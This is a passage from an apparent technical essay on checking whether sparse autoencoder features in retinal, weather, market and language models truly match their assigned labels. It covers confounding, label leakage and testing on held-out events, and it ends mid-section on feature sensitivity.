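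If the "age" and "sex" features held all of the model's information about age and sex and nothing else, deleting them would remove that information and leave the disease information intact. Sharma deleted every feature whose correlation with age or sex passed a threshold of 0.05. For RETFound, the AUROC for predicting sex barely changed, from 0.559 to 0.551, while the AUROC for macular degeneration, another eye disease, fell from 0.823 to 0.762. Removing two directions from the model's activity, one for age and one for sex, lowered the AUROC for macular degeneration by only 0.003. Information about sex is probably spread over many features that each fall below the threshold, while some of the deleted features also carry information about disease.

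Researchers don't anticipate every confounder. An ophthalmologist who didn't know the labels reviewed 19 RETFound features and judged 13 clinically meaningful. One of the rejected features predicted short-sightedness well but responded to the border of the image. Another predicted cataract and responded to haze. The second rejection is debatable because a clouded lens makes the photograph hazy, so haze may fairly describe how a cataract appears in the model's input.

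### Matching, and comparing people within a group

Adjustment uses a formula to remove the effect of age. Matching instead pairs each patient with a healthy person of about the same age and compares the feature's activation within the pairs. If a supposed glaucoma feature is no more active in the patients than in their matches, age probably explains the label.

Sharma used matching to study whole models. Sharma first removed the age and sex directions from a model's activity and retrained a simple disease classifier on the remainder. AUROC fell by between 0.008 and 0.090 in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and disease, some of which used chest X-rays. The classifier may have used age and sex as a shortcut, or the disease may change the image in the same way as ageing, so that removing age also removes signs of disease.

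Matching separates these explanations, because a shortcut based on age can't help once age no longer predicts the diagnosis. Sharma paired patients with healthy people whose ages differed by at most two years, then repeated the test on the pairs. As a control, Sharma subtracted the loss from removing directions based on randomly reassigned ages and sexes. After matching on age, a consistent loss remained in four of the 12 combinations, which seemed to point to shared biology. That loss disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex, which matching on age alone does not control for.

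The test isn't very sensitive, though. When Sharma artificially shifted the diseased eyes half a standard deviation along RETFound's age direction, removing age and sex reduced performance by 0.125 overall, but the matched test detected a loss of only 0.007 because the classifier had rebuilt most of the missing signal from other directions. Sharma sets the test's resolution at 0.005 and warns that it may miss smaller overlaps, so the results don't rule out some shared biology.

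An even simpler method is to compare people within one group. Among people without glaucoma, the disease can't explain why a glaucoma score rises with age. In healthy eyes, the correlation between the models' glaucoma scores and age was 0.26 to 0.30 in PAPILA and 0.07 to 0.11 in ODIR-5K. The ten healthy PAPILA eyes that RETFound scored highest belonged to people 15 years older, on average, than the ten it scored lowest. An ophthalmologist's estimates of the cup-to-disc ratio, a standard sign of glaucoma, were about the same for both sets of eyes.

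The same comparison shows whether a single feature follows age when the diagnosis is constant. A second comparison, within a narrow age band, shows whether the feature follows the diagnosis when age is nearly constant. But "healthy" people may have undiagnosed disease, which is more likely in older people, and people in the same age band can differ in other ways. Most of RETFound's loss on ODIR-5K (0.018 out of 0.022) occurred within age bands, which wrongly suggested shared biology until Sharma matched on sex.

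### Where these methods fail

All of these methods assume that someone has measured the confounder accurately. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. With these noisy ratings, a false association remained significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. A larger sample makes this error more likely, because the leftover correlation doesn't shrink and becomes easier to detect.

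In the Alzheimer's example, suppose half the variation in the recorded confounder is noise. Its correlations with the feature and the diagnosis then drop from 0.60 and 0.70 to about 0.42 and 0.49, and the partial correlation between the feature and the diagnosis rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Birth dates are accurate, but age in years is only a rough measure of how much a brain has aged. A feature that tracks brain ageing could therefore stay substantially correlated with diagnosis even after adjusting for calendar age or matching people by birth year.

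Adjustment with a straight line also misses curved relationships. If a feature and a disease are both common in the youngest and oldest people and rare in between, neither may correlate with age, so the formula changes nothing. Using ranks, as in *GeoSAE*, handles a curve that keeps rising, but not one that reverses direction. Matching on age handles both. Sharma found signs of this problem in the retinal models. After Sharma removed the age directions, a linear classifier could no longer predict whether someone was 60 or over, but a small neural network could. The network's AUROC for RETFound on ODIR-5K was 0.722 before removal and 0.715 after.

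Matching works poorly when the groups barely overlap. PAPILA yielded 79 pairs matched on age, too few to match on sex as well. In *The short-run causal effect of tumor detection and treatment on psychosocial well-being*, so few people without a tumour resembled the patients most likely to have one that many patients had to share a small set of controls. Allowing larger age differences produces more pairs but brings back some of the confounding. If every patient were over 70 and every healthy person under 60, no pairs would exist. It would still be possible to calculate a partial correlation, but only by assuming that the linear relationship continues where there are no data to check it.

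Adjustment can also remove part of what the label is meant to describe. Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, compared groups of 25 Alzheimer's patients with 79 healthy people whose average age was 76. Without adjustment, the oldest patients, who averaged 82, appeared to have lost grey matter across much of the brain. When the statistical model included age, they appeared to have lost none, although they clearly had dementia. Because those patients were older than the healthy group, the model could attribute the disease's effects to age.

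Dukart and colleagues addressed this by estimating the effect of age from healthy people only and subtracting it from everyone's scans. This recovered some of the loss in the oldest patients, including in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer's Disease* uses the same approach for the same reason. Nerrise and colleagues' formula estimates the effect of age from patients and healthy people together, so it may have hidden some real Alzheimer's features.

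The formula also can't show whether to adjust for a variable. Ageing raises the risk of Alzheimer's, but memory loss results from the disease, so adjusting for a memory score could make a good Alzheimer's feature look unrelated to the diagnosis. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the correlations and the statistical test can be identical whether the third variable is a confounder or a step in the causal chain. Researchers have to use what they know about the disease to decide which it is.

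### When the autoencoder merges two concepts

In the cases so far, the feature follows one variable, and the difficulty is finding out which. An autoencoder can also combine two correlated concepts in one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this happens when an autoencoder has fewer features than there are concepts to represent.

In one of their toy examples, the second of two concepts, here called "dementia", occurs only together with the first, "old". "Old" occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both occur in 10%, and neither occurs in the rest. The two concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the autoencoder has only one feature. If the feature's direction is exactly "old", it rebuilds that concept perfectly but misses "dementia" in the 10% of inputs where it occurs, for an average squared error of 0.100. The best direction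 is a mixture, 0.96 × old + 0.29 × dementia, with an error of 0.070, so training favours the mixture. A penalty on activity doesn't prevent this, because the mixed feature fires on the same inputs as a pure "old" feature would.

The mixed feature's activation is 0.96 for an old person without dementia and 1.25 for one with dementia. Its correlation is 0.99 with "old" and 0.54 with "dementia". After adjustment for "old", its correlation with "dementia" is exactly 1, because dementia accounts for all the remaining variation. A rule that adjusts for age and excludes it as a candidate label would label this feature "dementia" with apparent certainty. Adjusting for dementia instead gives a partial correlation of 1 with "old", but neither label alone is right.

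Features can also mix concepts that aren't nested. If two concepts are negatively correlated, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. Independent concepts didn't mix in the toy examples, and a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented mixing between weakly correlated ones.

Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They added one feature to an autoencoder with 8,192 features and continued training, and the new feature fired on links to stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in those links, which suggests it had previously covered part of the new feature's role. They also measured how far existing features shifted towards 64 new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest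 size tested. The *GeoSAE* autoencoder had only 161 working features, so some merging of age and disease would be unsurprising, although nobody has measured it there.

Allowing too few active features per input has a similar effect, even if the total number of features is large enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with 50 correlated concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder with 11 active features learned the concepts correctly. One with five learned mixtures of concepts, which gave a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit. Allowing too many active features also produced mixtures.

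In two small language models, features matched known concepts best when roughly 200 were active at a time, while many public autoencoders use fewer than 100. For models without a set of known concepts to test against, such as those in biology, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average similarity between feature directions. Features that share mixed-in concepts point in more similar directions, so a high average suggests that features are mixing concepts. The measure is better at ruling out settings that are far too sparse than at finding the best one.

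Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that features are separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this on a larger scale with *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial dataset with 16,384 known concepts. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also have to rebuild the data from smaller subsets of their features, matched the known concepts best despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active features one at a time, improved reconstruction without learning the concepts.

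Merging could also explain some of the features on both of Sharma's lists. One way to check is to train autoencoders on the same activity with more features, or with more of them active at a time. If a feature splits into one that follows age and one that follows glaucoma, the original autoencoder created the mixture. If it doesn't split at any setting, the model itself may represent the two together, and the label should name both.

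## When the indicator is built from the model's own inputs

A feature can match an indicator because the researchers inadvertently gave the model information that defines the indicator. They may have calculated the indicator from the model's own inputs, or trained the model to predict the indicator and then searched for a feature that matches it. Both are forms of leakage, and they guarantee some agreement between the model and the indicator.

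### Shared inputs and extra training

Suppose one of the model's inputs is 20-day volatility, and researchers call any day when it is above 2% a "bear" day. Any feature that rises steadily with volatility will then have an F1 of 1 at some cutoff, even in a network with random weights. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives a similar example, in which someone clusters data and then tries to predict the clusters from the same data.

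Using the same variable to define a label and as an input to the model isn't always a mistake. Doctors diagnose some illnesses by a consensus definition that refers to certain measurements, and *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) points out that a model can legitimately use those measurements. But a high score then shows only that the model can reproduce the definition.

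The indicator can also leak in through training. If a network is trained to predict bear days, its activity will come to separate them from other days, and an autoencoder will probably find a "bear" feature. That label may well be accurate, but the feature isn't evidence that the network learned to distinguish bear markets from forecasting prices alone.

Leakage through shared inputs resembles confounding, since in both cases something other than the claimed meaning produces the correlation. But a confounder's link to the indicator has exceptions in the real world, and matching relies on them. For example, Alzheimer's is more common in old people, but many old people don't have it, so researchers can compare people of the same age with and without the disease. If a formula computes the indicator from the model's inputs, no two days have the same inputs and different labels, so matching is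 impossible. More data doesn't help, because the formula produces the same agreement every year.

Leakage is common in research that uses machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected surveys that had found errors in 329 papers across 17 fields. They also reanalysed studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression did. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage largely disappeared.

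### The Mamba market study

Roy and colleagues found both kinds of leakage in their own work. They had trained a six-layer Mamba, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. A learned gate controls how much each step changes the summary. The data covered fifty large companies in the S&P 500 share index, daily from 2004 to 2025. The network received 33 inputs in windows of 60 trading days, and its main task was to predict the return over the next five days.

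The labels "bull", "bear" and "sideways" came from a hidden Markov model. This is a statistical model that assumes the market is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values and its own odds of switching to another state. Roy and colleagues fitted three states to four variables:

- the daily return of the S&P 500;
- its volatility over 20 days;
- the gap between 10-year and 3-month US Treasury yields;
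- the return of the whole stock market above the risk-free rate.

The states were named by their average returns. Half the days were bull days and 12.2% were bear days. The four variables overlapped with the network's inputs, and the network was also trained to predict the regime label, a task given a weight of 0.1.

In this first version, the last layer's features recovered the labels with an average F1 of 1.00 across the three regimes. Roy and colleagues had also checked the labels against official US recessions and found an overlap of about 57%. That is some evidence that the labels mean something, but it doesn't show whether the network had already received them.

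Roy and colleagues then removed three inputs (the VIX, the yield gap and the market return) and the extra task. They made sure the fifty companies were ones an investor could have picked at the time, rather than today's survivors. As a further test, they built a composite label from variables that were not among the model's inputs.

| Used to predict the regime | F1, original labels | F1, independent labels |
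|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Features of the trained Mamba | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Features of an untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| The trained Mamba's activity, without an autoencoder | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

The features did no better than logistic regression on the inputs, and training the network raised the score by only 0.034. A difference that small means little, because the scores may cover only about 15 separate regimes. Roy and colleagues set aside the last 15% of days for testing. If the scores come from those days, they cover about 700 days, and the average regime lasted 47 days.

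The random baseline of 0.077 is too low to be a useful comparison, because guessing among three regimes should score around 0.3, as it does on the independent labels. On the original labels, the features had an accuracy of 77.6% but an F1 of 0.398, probably because one regime dominated the test days and the classifier usually chose it.

The result also comes from a network that couldn't forecast returns. Its R² was −0.008, slightly worse than always predicting the average return. A market model that can forecast returns might still represent regimes.

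### Separating the two causes

Roy and colleagues tried the four combinations of inputs and training to find out which kind of leakage had produced the perfect score. They report the results for a single cause only as a range.

| | Without the extra task | With the extra task |
|---|---|---|
| Three inputs removed | 0.398 | About 0.37–0.40 |
| Three inputs present | About 0.37–0.40 | Nearly 1.00 |

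Neither cause has a measurable effect alone, so if their effects simply added up, the last cell would also be about 0.40. Almost all of the 0.6 increase therefore comes from the combination. A plausible explanation is that the extra task rewards the network for arranging its activity by regime, while the three inputs supply the information to do this accurately. Forecasting returns doesn't reward that arrangement, even when the information is available.

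Changing only one factor would have been misleading. Adding only the three inputs back to the controlled version would have suggested that shared inputs were harmless, and adding only the extra task back would have suggested the same about supervision. Removing one factor from the original version would have led someone to blame whichever factor they removed.

Roy and colleagues also kept the 20-day volatility of the S&P 500 as an input throughout, although it helps define the labels. Even 0.398 may therefore include some leakage, though they call the controlled results "leakage-free".

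### Why the usual checks passed

The original findings had passed a random-label test, which shuffles the labels and checks whether the classifier can still predict them. If the score stays high, the classifier is flexible enough to memorise anything. The score fell, as it should for a real relationship. But leakage also creates a real relationship between the features and the correct labels, so shuffling would lower the score in that case too.

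The tests on separate periods failed to detect the problem for a similar reason. F1 was about 1.00 in the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID crash, stressful periods before 2015 and the last part of the data. These tests would have detected a pattern that held in only one period, but the labels in every period came from the same hidden Markov model, and the network had always received the inputs used to compute them. Roy and colleagues withdrew both sets of tests as evidence. When they instead used official recession dates and held out the COVID recession, balanced accuracy was 53.4% for the features and 53.5% for the raw inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

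The perfect score was a reason for suspicion. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists implausibly high performance from one or a few variables as a warning sign of label leakage and recommends checking where each variable came from and when it became available.

### Removing features chosen by the label

Roy and colleagues also reported that some features were specific to bear markets. They picked the 50 features whose activations differed most between regimes, set them to zero, and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. For bear features, the change was 14 times as large on bear days as on other days.

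This ratio follows from how they chose the features. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 7 on bear days and 0.5 on bull days. Its direction has length 1, so removing the feature changes the activity by the same amounts. The ratio is 14 to 1 whatever the network does with the feature. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this kind of error as circular analysis, or "double dipping". Vul and colleagues found it in brain imaging papers.

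The new version also selected features without using the labels. The next table shows the size of the change in internal activity.

| How the features were chosen | Bear days | Sideways days | Bull days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between regimes | 0.951 | 0.916 | 0.930 |
| Variance | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| How often they fire | 0.963 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| At random | 0.243 | 0.194 | 0.120 |

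The specificity disappeared, and Roy and colleagues withdrew the claim. Oddly, the random features are now the most specific to bear markets, with twice the effect on bear days as on bull days. The effects in the other rows may be too close to their maximum to show any difference. Only 67 to 69 features in each layer ever fired, so removing 50 of the most active ones removes most of the activity on any day. The experiment refutes the argument for bear features, but it could easily have missed one or two real ones.

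Roy and colleagues also measured how removing features affected the forecasts. Removing all the working features in the last layer raised the squared error by 0.122, about 66 times the network's normal error, while removing the same number of random features raised it by 0.00002. Removing random features was bound to have little effect if most of them never fire. Because the network has no forecasting skill, Roy and colleagues conclude only that the features are connected to the output.

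The other withdrawn findings included a claim that different layers handled crises, noise and trends. The average gate value in the controlled version was between 0.717 and 0.732 in every layer and regime. A regime-change detector had supposedly reached 100% precision, but it had flagged almost no days. At its new setting, 2.2% of the days it flagged had real changes, compared with an average of 2.1% when Roy and colleagues circularly shifted the dates of the changes.

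### Correlations with outside indicators

One positive finding remained. Some features of the last layer correlated strongly with measures of market stress, even without the extra task.

| Indicator | Strongest correlation | Relation to the network's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Realized S&P 500 volatility | 0.839 | Is an input |
| VIX | 0.791 | Removed, but close to realized volatility |
| St. Louis Fed stress index | 0.793 | Not an input |
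| Official recession status | 0.718 | Not an input |
| SKEW | −0.43 | Not an input |
| VVIX | 0.32 | Not an input |

Roy and colleagues discount their own first two correlations. Realized volatility is how much prices have recently moved, and the network receives it directly. The VIX is the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days. The two are nearly collinear (one almost determines the other), so removing the VIX removed little information. The researchers treat the other four indicators as having no overlap with the inputs.

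For the stress index, this is only partly true. *National Economic Trends* (2010) describes how the St. Louis Fed calculates the index from 18 market series. The bank standardizes each series, finds the weighted combination that captures as much of their joint variation as possible, and scales the result. The series include the VIX and the gap between 10-year and 3-month Treasury yields, both of which Roy and colleagues had removed from the network's inputs because they overlapped with the labels. In 2010, the VIX had a weight of 0.110, and the largest weight was 0.125. The index also includes the extra yield on risky corporate bonds, which is approximated by an input the network kept.

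The second version of the index replaced the levels of interest rates and stock prices with their daily changes, according to FRED Blog's *The St. Louis Fed’s Financial Stress Index, Version 2.0*. The version that Roy and colleagues used still combines 18 series of the same broad types. A feature that only measures recent volatility would correlate with the index because the index includes a measure closely related to volatility and its other components tend to move with volatility. A partial correlation that controls for realized volatility would show whether the feature with the 0.793 correlation has anything else in common with the index.

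The recession dates are much further from the model's inputs, because they don't come from stock prices or volatility. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets them, and according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee gives most weight to personal income and employment. But the data include only two recessions, which together cover about 20 of the 264 months from 2004 to 2025. Using daily values adds no information, since each one repeats a monthly value.

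Suppose a feature is on only during all 20 of those months and 16 other turbulent months. Its correlation with recession status is 0.72, almost exactly the 0.718 that Roy and colleagues report. "Volatile markets" would describe this feature better than "recession", because it is on in 16 months without a recession. Their feature also has a correlation of 0.771 with the stress index, so the two indicators aren't independent evidence for the finding.

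SKEW and VVIX also come from option prices. The exchange company Cboe calculates SKEW from how lopsided the expected returns of the S&P 500 are, and it rises with the perceived risk of an extreme fall. Schwab's *What's the VVIX, and Why Does It Matter?* explains that VVIX is the expected volatility of the VIX. The weak results for these indices count against a broad label such as "crisis risk", but they don't refute "market stress", because neither index measures how stressed markets are overall. They also fit Roy and colleagues' suspicion that the features follow the volatility of the inputs, since the correlations are strong mainly for indicators that move with volatility.

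### Could drift explain the correlations?

Roy and colleagues used circular shifts to test the regime-change detector, but they report no comparable test for the indicator correlations. These series are likely to need one. The network's neighbouring 60-day input windows share 59 days, so its features probably change slowly, as financial stress does.

The 67 working features and seven indicators (realized volatility has a 5-day and a 20-day version) would make 469 pairs. For 500 such pairs, the effective sample size formula showed that the largest correlation arising by chance would typically be 0.42 if both series had a day-to-day correlation of 0.99, and 0.83 if both had 0.998. The observed 0.793 lies between these values, so whether it is significant depends on exactly how slowly the feature moves. SKEW's −0.43 could easily be chance under either assumption.

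Volatility is an obvious explanation for the stress correlation, so chance is probably not the main one. A circular-shift test couldn't distinguish this explanation from a learned concept of stress, because a feature and an index that both depend on volatility would also pass, since they match best when their dates line up.

### How independent does an indicator need to be?

An indicator has to be related to the inputs in some way, because a model can't represent something if its inputs contain no information about it. GraphCast's sea-ice features are interesting because ice affects the temperatures and winds that the model does receive. But the indicator needs to be measured separately from the inputs, so that it could have failed to match the feature.

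*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) shows a partial way to do this. It also uses a hidden Markov model to find market regimes, with eight inputs that include the VIX, and compares the regimes with a daily stress index from the US Office of Financial Research. The index's median rises from −2.38 in the calmest regime to 4.89 in the most stressed. But the index also draws on the VIX, so some of this agreement is built in. The study therefore repeats the comparison using only the part of the index that covers funding conditions, which the eight inputs don't include, and the regimes fall in the same order. This is better evidence, but confounding remains possible because funding problems and volatility often occur together.

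It makes sense to start with the checks that can rule out an indicator most cheaply:

1. Trace the indicator back to its raw measurements and compare these with the model's inputs. This includes close substitutes, such as realized volatility for the VIX, and any use of later data. It requires a full list of inputs, and Kapoor and Narayanan found that reading the papers on civil war would not have revealed any of the errors. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, warns that illegitimate inputs are easier to miss when there are many. One of its examples is a model that predicted high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs.
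2. Look for the indicator in the training. It may have been an extra task, as in the Mamba study, or someone may have used it to choose a version of the model or the features to study.
3. Predict the indicator from the raw inputs with a simple model such as logistic regression. If this works as well as the feature, the match is no evidence that the network has learned anything more.
4. Repeat the search for matching features in an untrained copy of the network.
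5. Retrain the network without the suspect inputs, without the extra task, and without both. This was affordable for Roy and colleagues, whose computing cost about $20 in total, but would be far more expensive for a large model.
6. Test the remaining correlation against drift, confounders and new events. Doing this first can give false confidence, because a leaked label can pass all three.

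## Testing a label on new events

A correct label should hold for storms, patients or market crises that weren't used to choose it. Datasets with millions of rows contain far fewer events on which to check this, because most rows are repeated measurements of the same events.

### New rows are not new events

Researchers who study GraphCast usually take one snapshot of the atmosphere every six hours. A cyclone that lasts five days appears in 20 of these snapshots, and each looks much like the one before. Suppose someone splits the snapshots randomly into two halves, chooses a feature using the first half and tests it on the second. For a mid-storm snapshot in the second half, there is a 75% chance that the first half contains the snapshot taken six hours earlier, the one taken six hours later, or both. The chance that the first half contains no snapshots of that storm is about one in 500,000.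 A feature that responds to something specific to that storm, such as the shape of the nearby coast, will pass this test and then fail on the next storm.

Repeated scans of one patient cause the same problem, and so do the days of one market crisis.

Repetition also makes results look more precise than they are. If each event supplies m rows, and scores from the same event have a correlation of ρ, then n rows are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

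effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A set of 4,118 records from 205 cyclones has about 20 records per storm. If the correlation ρ between records from the same storm is 0.5, the set is equivalent to about 390 independent records, and if ρ is 0.9, to about 230. Adjusting the sample size this way corrects the error bars, but a feature's test score is still inflated if the feature was selected using near-copies of the test data. Removing that bias requires keeping all records from the same event on one side of the split.

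What counts as one event depends on how broadly the label is meant to apply. Storms in the same season form over the same unusually warm or cool water, so a label meant for any year needs to be tested on other years. A label for a disease needs to be tested on patients from other hospitals, so replication in a second cohort is better evidence than extra patients from the first. No way of splitting the data helps if a formula computes the indicator from the model's inputs.

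### Choosing on some events and testing on others

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the events into two sets before computing any scores.
2. Use the first set to choose the feature, the wording of its label, the activation cutoff and the score.
3. Write down what result on the second set would count against the label.
4. Run the test on the second set once, and report the result even if the label fails.

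If the label fails and the researcher tries the runner-up feature on the same events, the researcher is now using those events to choose the feature and needs new ones for the next test. It matters less if the test events were in the autoencoder's training data, because training doesn't use the indicator. But an autoencoder with thousands of features might learn one that responds only to a single long-lived storm, so it is safer to keep the test events out of its training data too.

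Testing a label on a handful of events can't establish much. Suppose the label "tropical cyclone" passes on a storm if the feature's F1 for that storm is above 0.4. For each result, the table gives the lowest plausible overall pass rate. If the true rate were any lower, a result at least that good would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Storms tested | Storms passed | Lowest plausible pass rate |
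|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 50 | 94% |

A feature can pass on five out of five storms even if it fails on almost half of all storms. A five-storm test can also reject a good label, since a feature that passes on 80% of storms has only a 33% chance of passing on all five. Testing several candidates makes a false match more likely. If 20 unrelated features each pass on half of all storms, there is a 47% chance that at least one passes on all five. With ten storms, that chance falls to 2%. Some indicators have fewer than five events to test, such as the two recessions in Roy and colleagues' data.

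### Two studies of storms in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette compared GraphCast's features with volunteers' maps of tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and blocking (a stalled pressure pattern that holds up the weather around it). For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression that uses the feature's activation at a mesh point to predict whether that point lies inside a cyclone. Only about one point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, or roughly four per map.

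The best cyclone feature had an F1 of 0.48. If its precision and recall were equal, it would find about two of the four cyclone points and wrongly flag about two of the other 41,000. The best single neuron scored 0.01, so the autoencoder made a large difference for cyclones.

It made much less difference for atmospheric rivers, where a single neuron scored 0.30, worse than all but one of the autoencoders but still competitive. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that this is because atmospheric rivers correlate strongly with the amount of water vapour in the air. A feature labelled "atmospheric river" should therefore track these events better than a simple map of water vapour does before anyone accepts the label.

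None of their autoencoders had a feature that scored above 0.1 for blocking. This may be because meteorologists usually define blocking by how long it lasts, often several days, while GraphCast receives only two states of the atmosphere six hours apart. The failure makes the cyclone result somewhat more convincing, because it shows that a search through thousands of features doesn't always produce a match.

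MacMillan and Ouellette trained the autoencoders on 40 years of data from 1979 to 2019 and used the volunteers' maps for 2019 to 2021. The number of training vectors fits 40 full years, which would end with 2018, so the storms were new, or nearly all new, to the autoencoder. But they don't describe dividing those three years further, so they appear to have used the same storms to choose one feature from 4,096 and to score it.

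They also show that the feature's average activation over the three years matches a map of where cyclones occurred. This is weak evidence, because cyclones form in the same ocean basins every year and a feature for warm tropical water would produce a similar map. When they trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, its features mostly responded to particular regions of the globe. Predicting cyclones from location and month alone would be a useful baseline.

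Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, used official storm tracks instead of volunteers' maps. They counted a point as part of a cyclone if it was within the radius of 34-knot winds, and counted a feature as firing if its activation was above zero. Across 2,115 snapshots from 2018 and 2019, the best feature in their main autoencoder had a median F1 of 0.512, close to MacMillan and Ouellette's figure.

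Both GraphCast and the autoencoders had trained only on data up to 2017, so all 205 cyclones were new to them. However, Liu and colleagues used the same storms to choose the best feature and to measure its F1. Luck in the selection probably added little to the main result, because the runner-up scored only 0.203. It could matter more in the other autoencoders. The team trained five with different random starting points, and the best feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, with a lead over the runner-up as small as 0.027. These repetitions test whether the result depends on one autoencoder. Choosing the feature on the 2018 storms and scoring it on the 2019 storms would also test whether the result depends on the storms used, with almost no extra work.

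Hurricane Dorian in 2019 shows that "well-organized tropical cyclone" would be a more accurate label than "tropical cyclone". In the storm's early days, the feature was weak and covered only part of it. The feature's F1 rose to 0.846 when Dorian was close to its strongest and fell again as the storm decayed. The median F1 may also overstate how well the feature matches cyclones, because it gives every snapshot equal weight and long-lived storms supply the most snapshots. Dorian alone supplied 56 in the period that Liu and colleagues plotted. A median with one score per storm would give each storm equal weight.

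Liu and colleagues also tested whether each layer's best feature matched the cyclone's present position or its position six hours later, which is the time GraphCast is predicting. In the first seven layers, the present position fitted at least as well. From the eighth layer on, the later position fitted better. This finding is more credible because they had chosen each feature for its match with the present position, which biased the test against the later one. They note that all of these results show that features correspond to outside measurements, not that GraphCast uses those features.

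### Testing the sentence instead of the feature

In the storm studies, the label was the name of an existing indicator. When a language model writes the label instead, the label can be wrong even if the feature is a good predictor. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that tests the label's accuracy and the feature's predictive power separately. The method looks for what in a text predicts some outcome, such as which of two headlines for the same article gets more clicks.

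1. Convert every text into a vector with an existing embedding model, and train an autoencoder on the vectors.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that leaves only 20 features in use.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. One answer was that the headline mentions being surprised or shocked. Repeat this three times and keep the description that best separates further examples.
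4. Give the descriptions to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and have it mark which ones apply to each text in a set that no earlier step has used.
5. Test whether these marks predict the outcome in the new texts.

The last two steps don't use the feature's activations. If the feature predicts clicks but its description is wrong, the marks will usually fail to predict them. But a wrong description can still pass. For example, a feature that responds to capital letters in headlines, such as "WOW", might be described as "mentions being surprised". That description will pass if surprise attracts clicks. The test therefore supports a claim about headlines, not about what the feature represents.

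Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power can disappear between the feature and its description. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two shares of texts without the property)

Suppose a feature fires on 5% of headlines, its description also applies to 5%, and headlines that activate it win 20 percentage points more often. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so headlines that fit the description must win at least 9 points more often. If both are 0.8, the right-hand side is about 0.21, which is larger than the 20-point difference, so headlines that fit the description may not win more often at all. Movva and colleagues measured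 the match on balanced samples, which can inflate precision, so the test on new texts matters more.

The method produced 20 descriptions each for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of these 60, 45 significantly predicted the outcome in new texts after a Bonferroni correction, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. The best version of the method without the autoencoder produced 30 significant predictors. Descriptions of autoencoder features also matched the features better, with an average F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.64 for the best alternative.

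Most of the individual effects were small. Knowing whether a headline mentioned surprise predicted the winner with an AUROC of only 0.56, and all 20 headline descriptions together reached 0.69. All of the speeches, including the new ones, came from the Congress of 2005 to 2007, so the test doesn't show that a description would still distinguish the parties in another Congress.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, argues that this is the kind of work that sparse autoencoders do best. It reviews large evaluations in which simpler methods beat autoencoders at detecting a concept the researcher had specified, or at making a model talk about it. Autoencoders did better when the researcher didn't know in advance which concept to look for. The paper argues that this is because an unreliable feature directly harms detection and steering but does little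 damage in a search for ideas. Once a feature has suggested a concept, people can annotate the data for that concept and ignore the feature.

Peng and colleagues discuss the objections that the most important problems may involve known concepts and that their division is too neat, since autoencoders have also had some success with known concepts. Their argument implies a further limit, which is that researchers can discard the activations when studying what makes people click, but not when studying what a network represents, because then the claim is about the activations.

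### New text that should activate the feature

Reading the examples that activate a feature can show whether they have something in common, but not how often the feature misses similar text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without a label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

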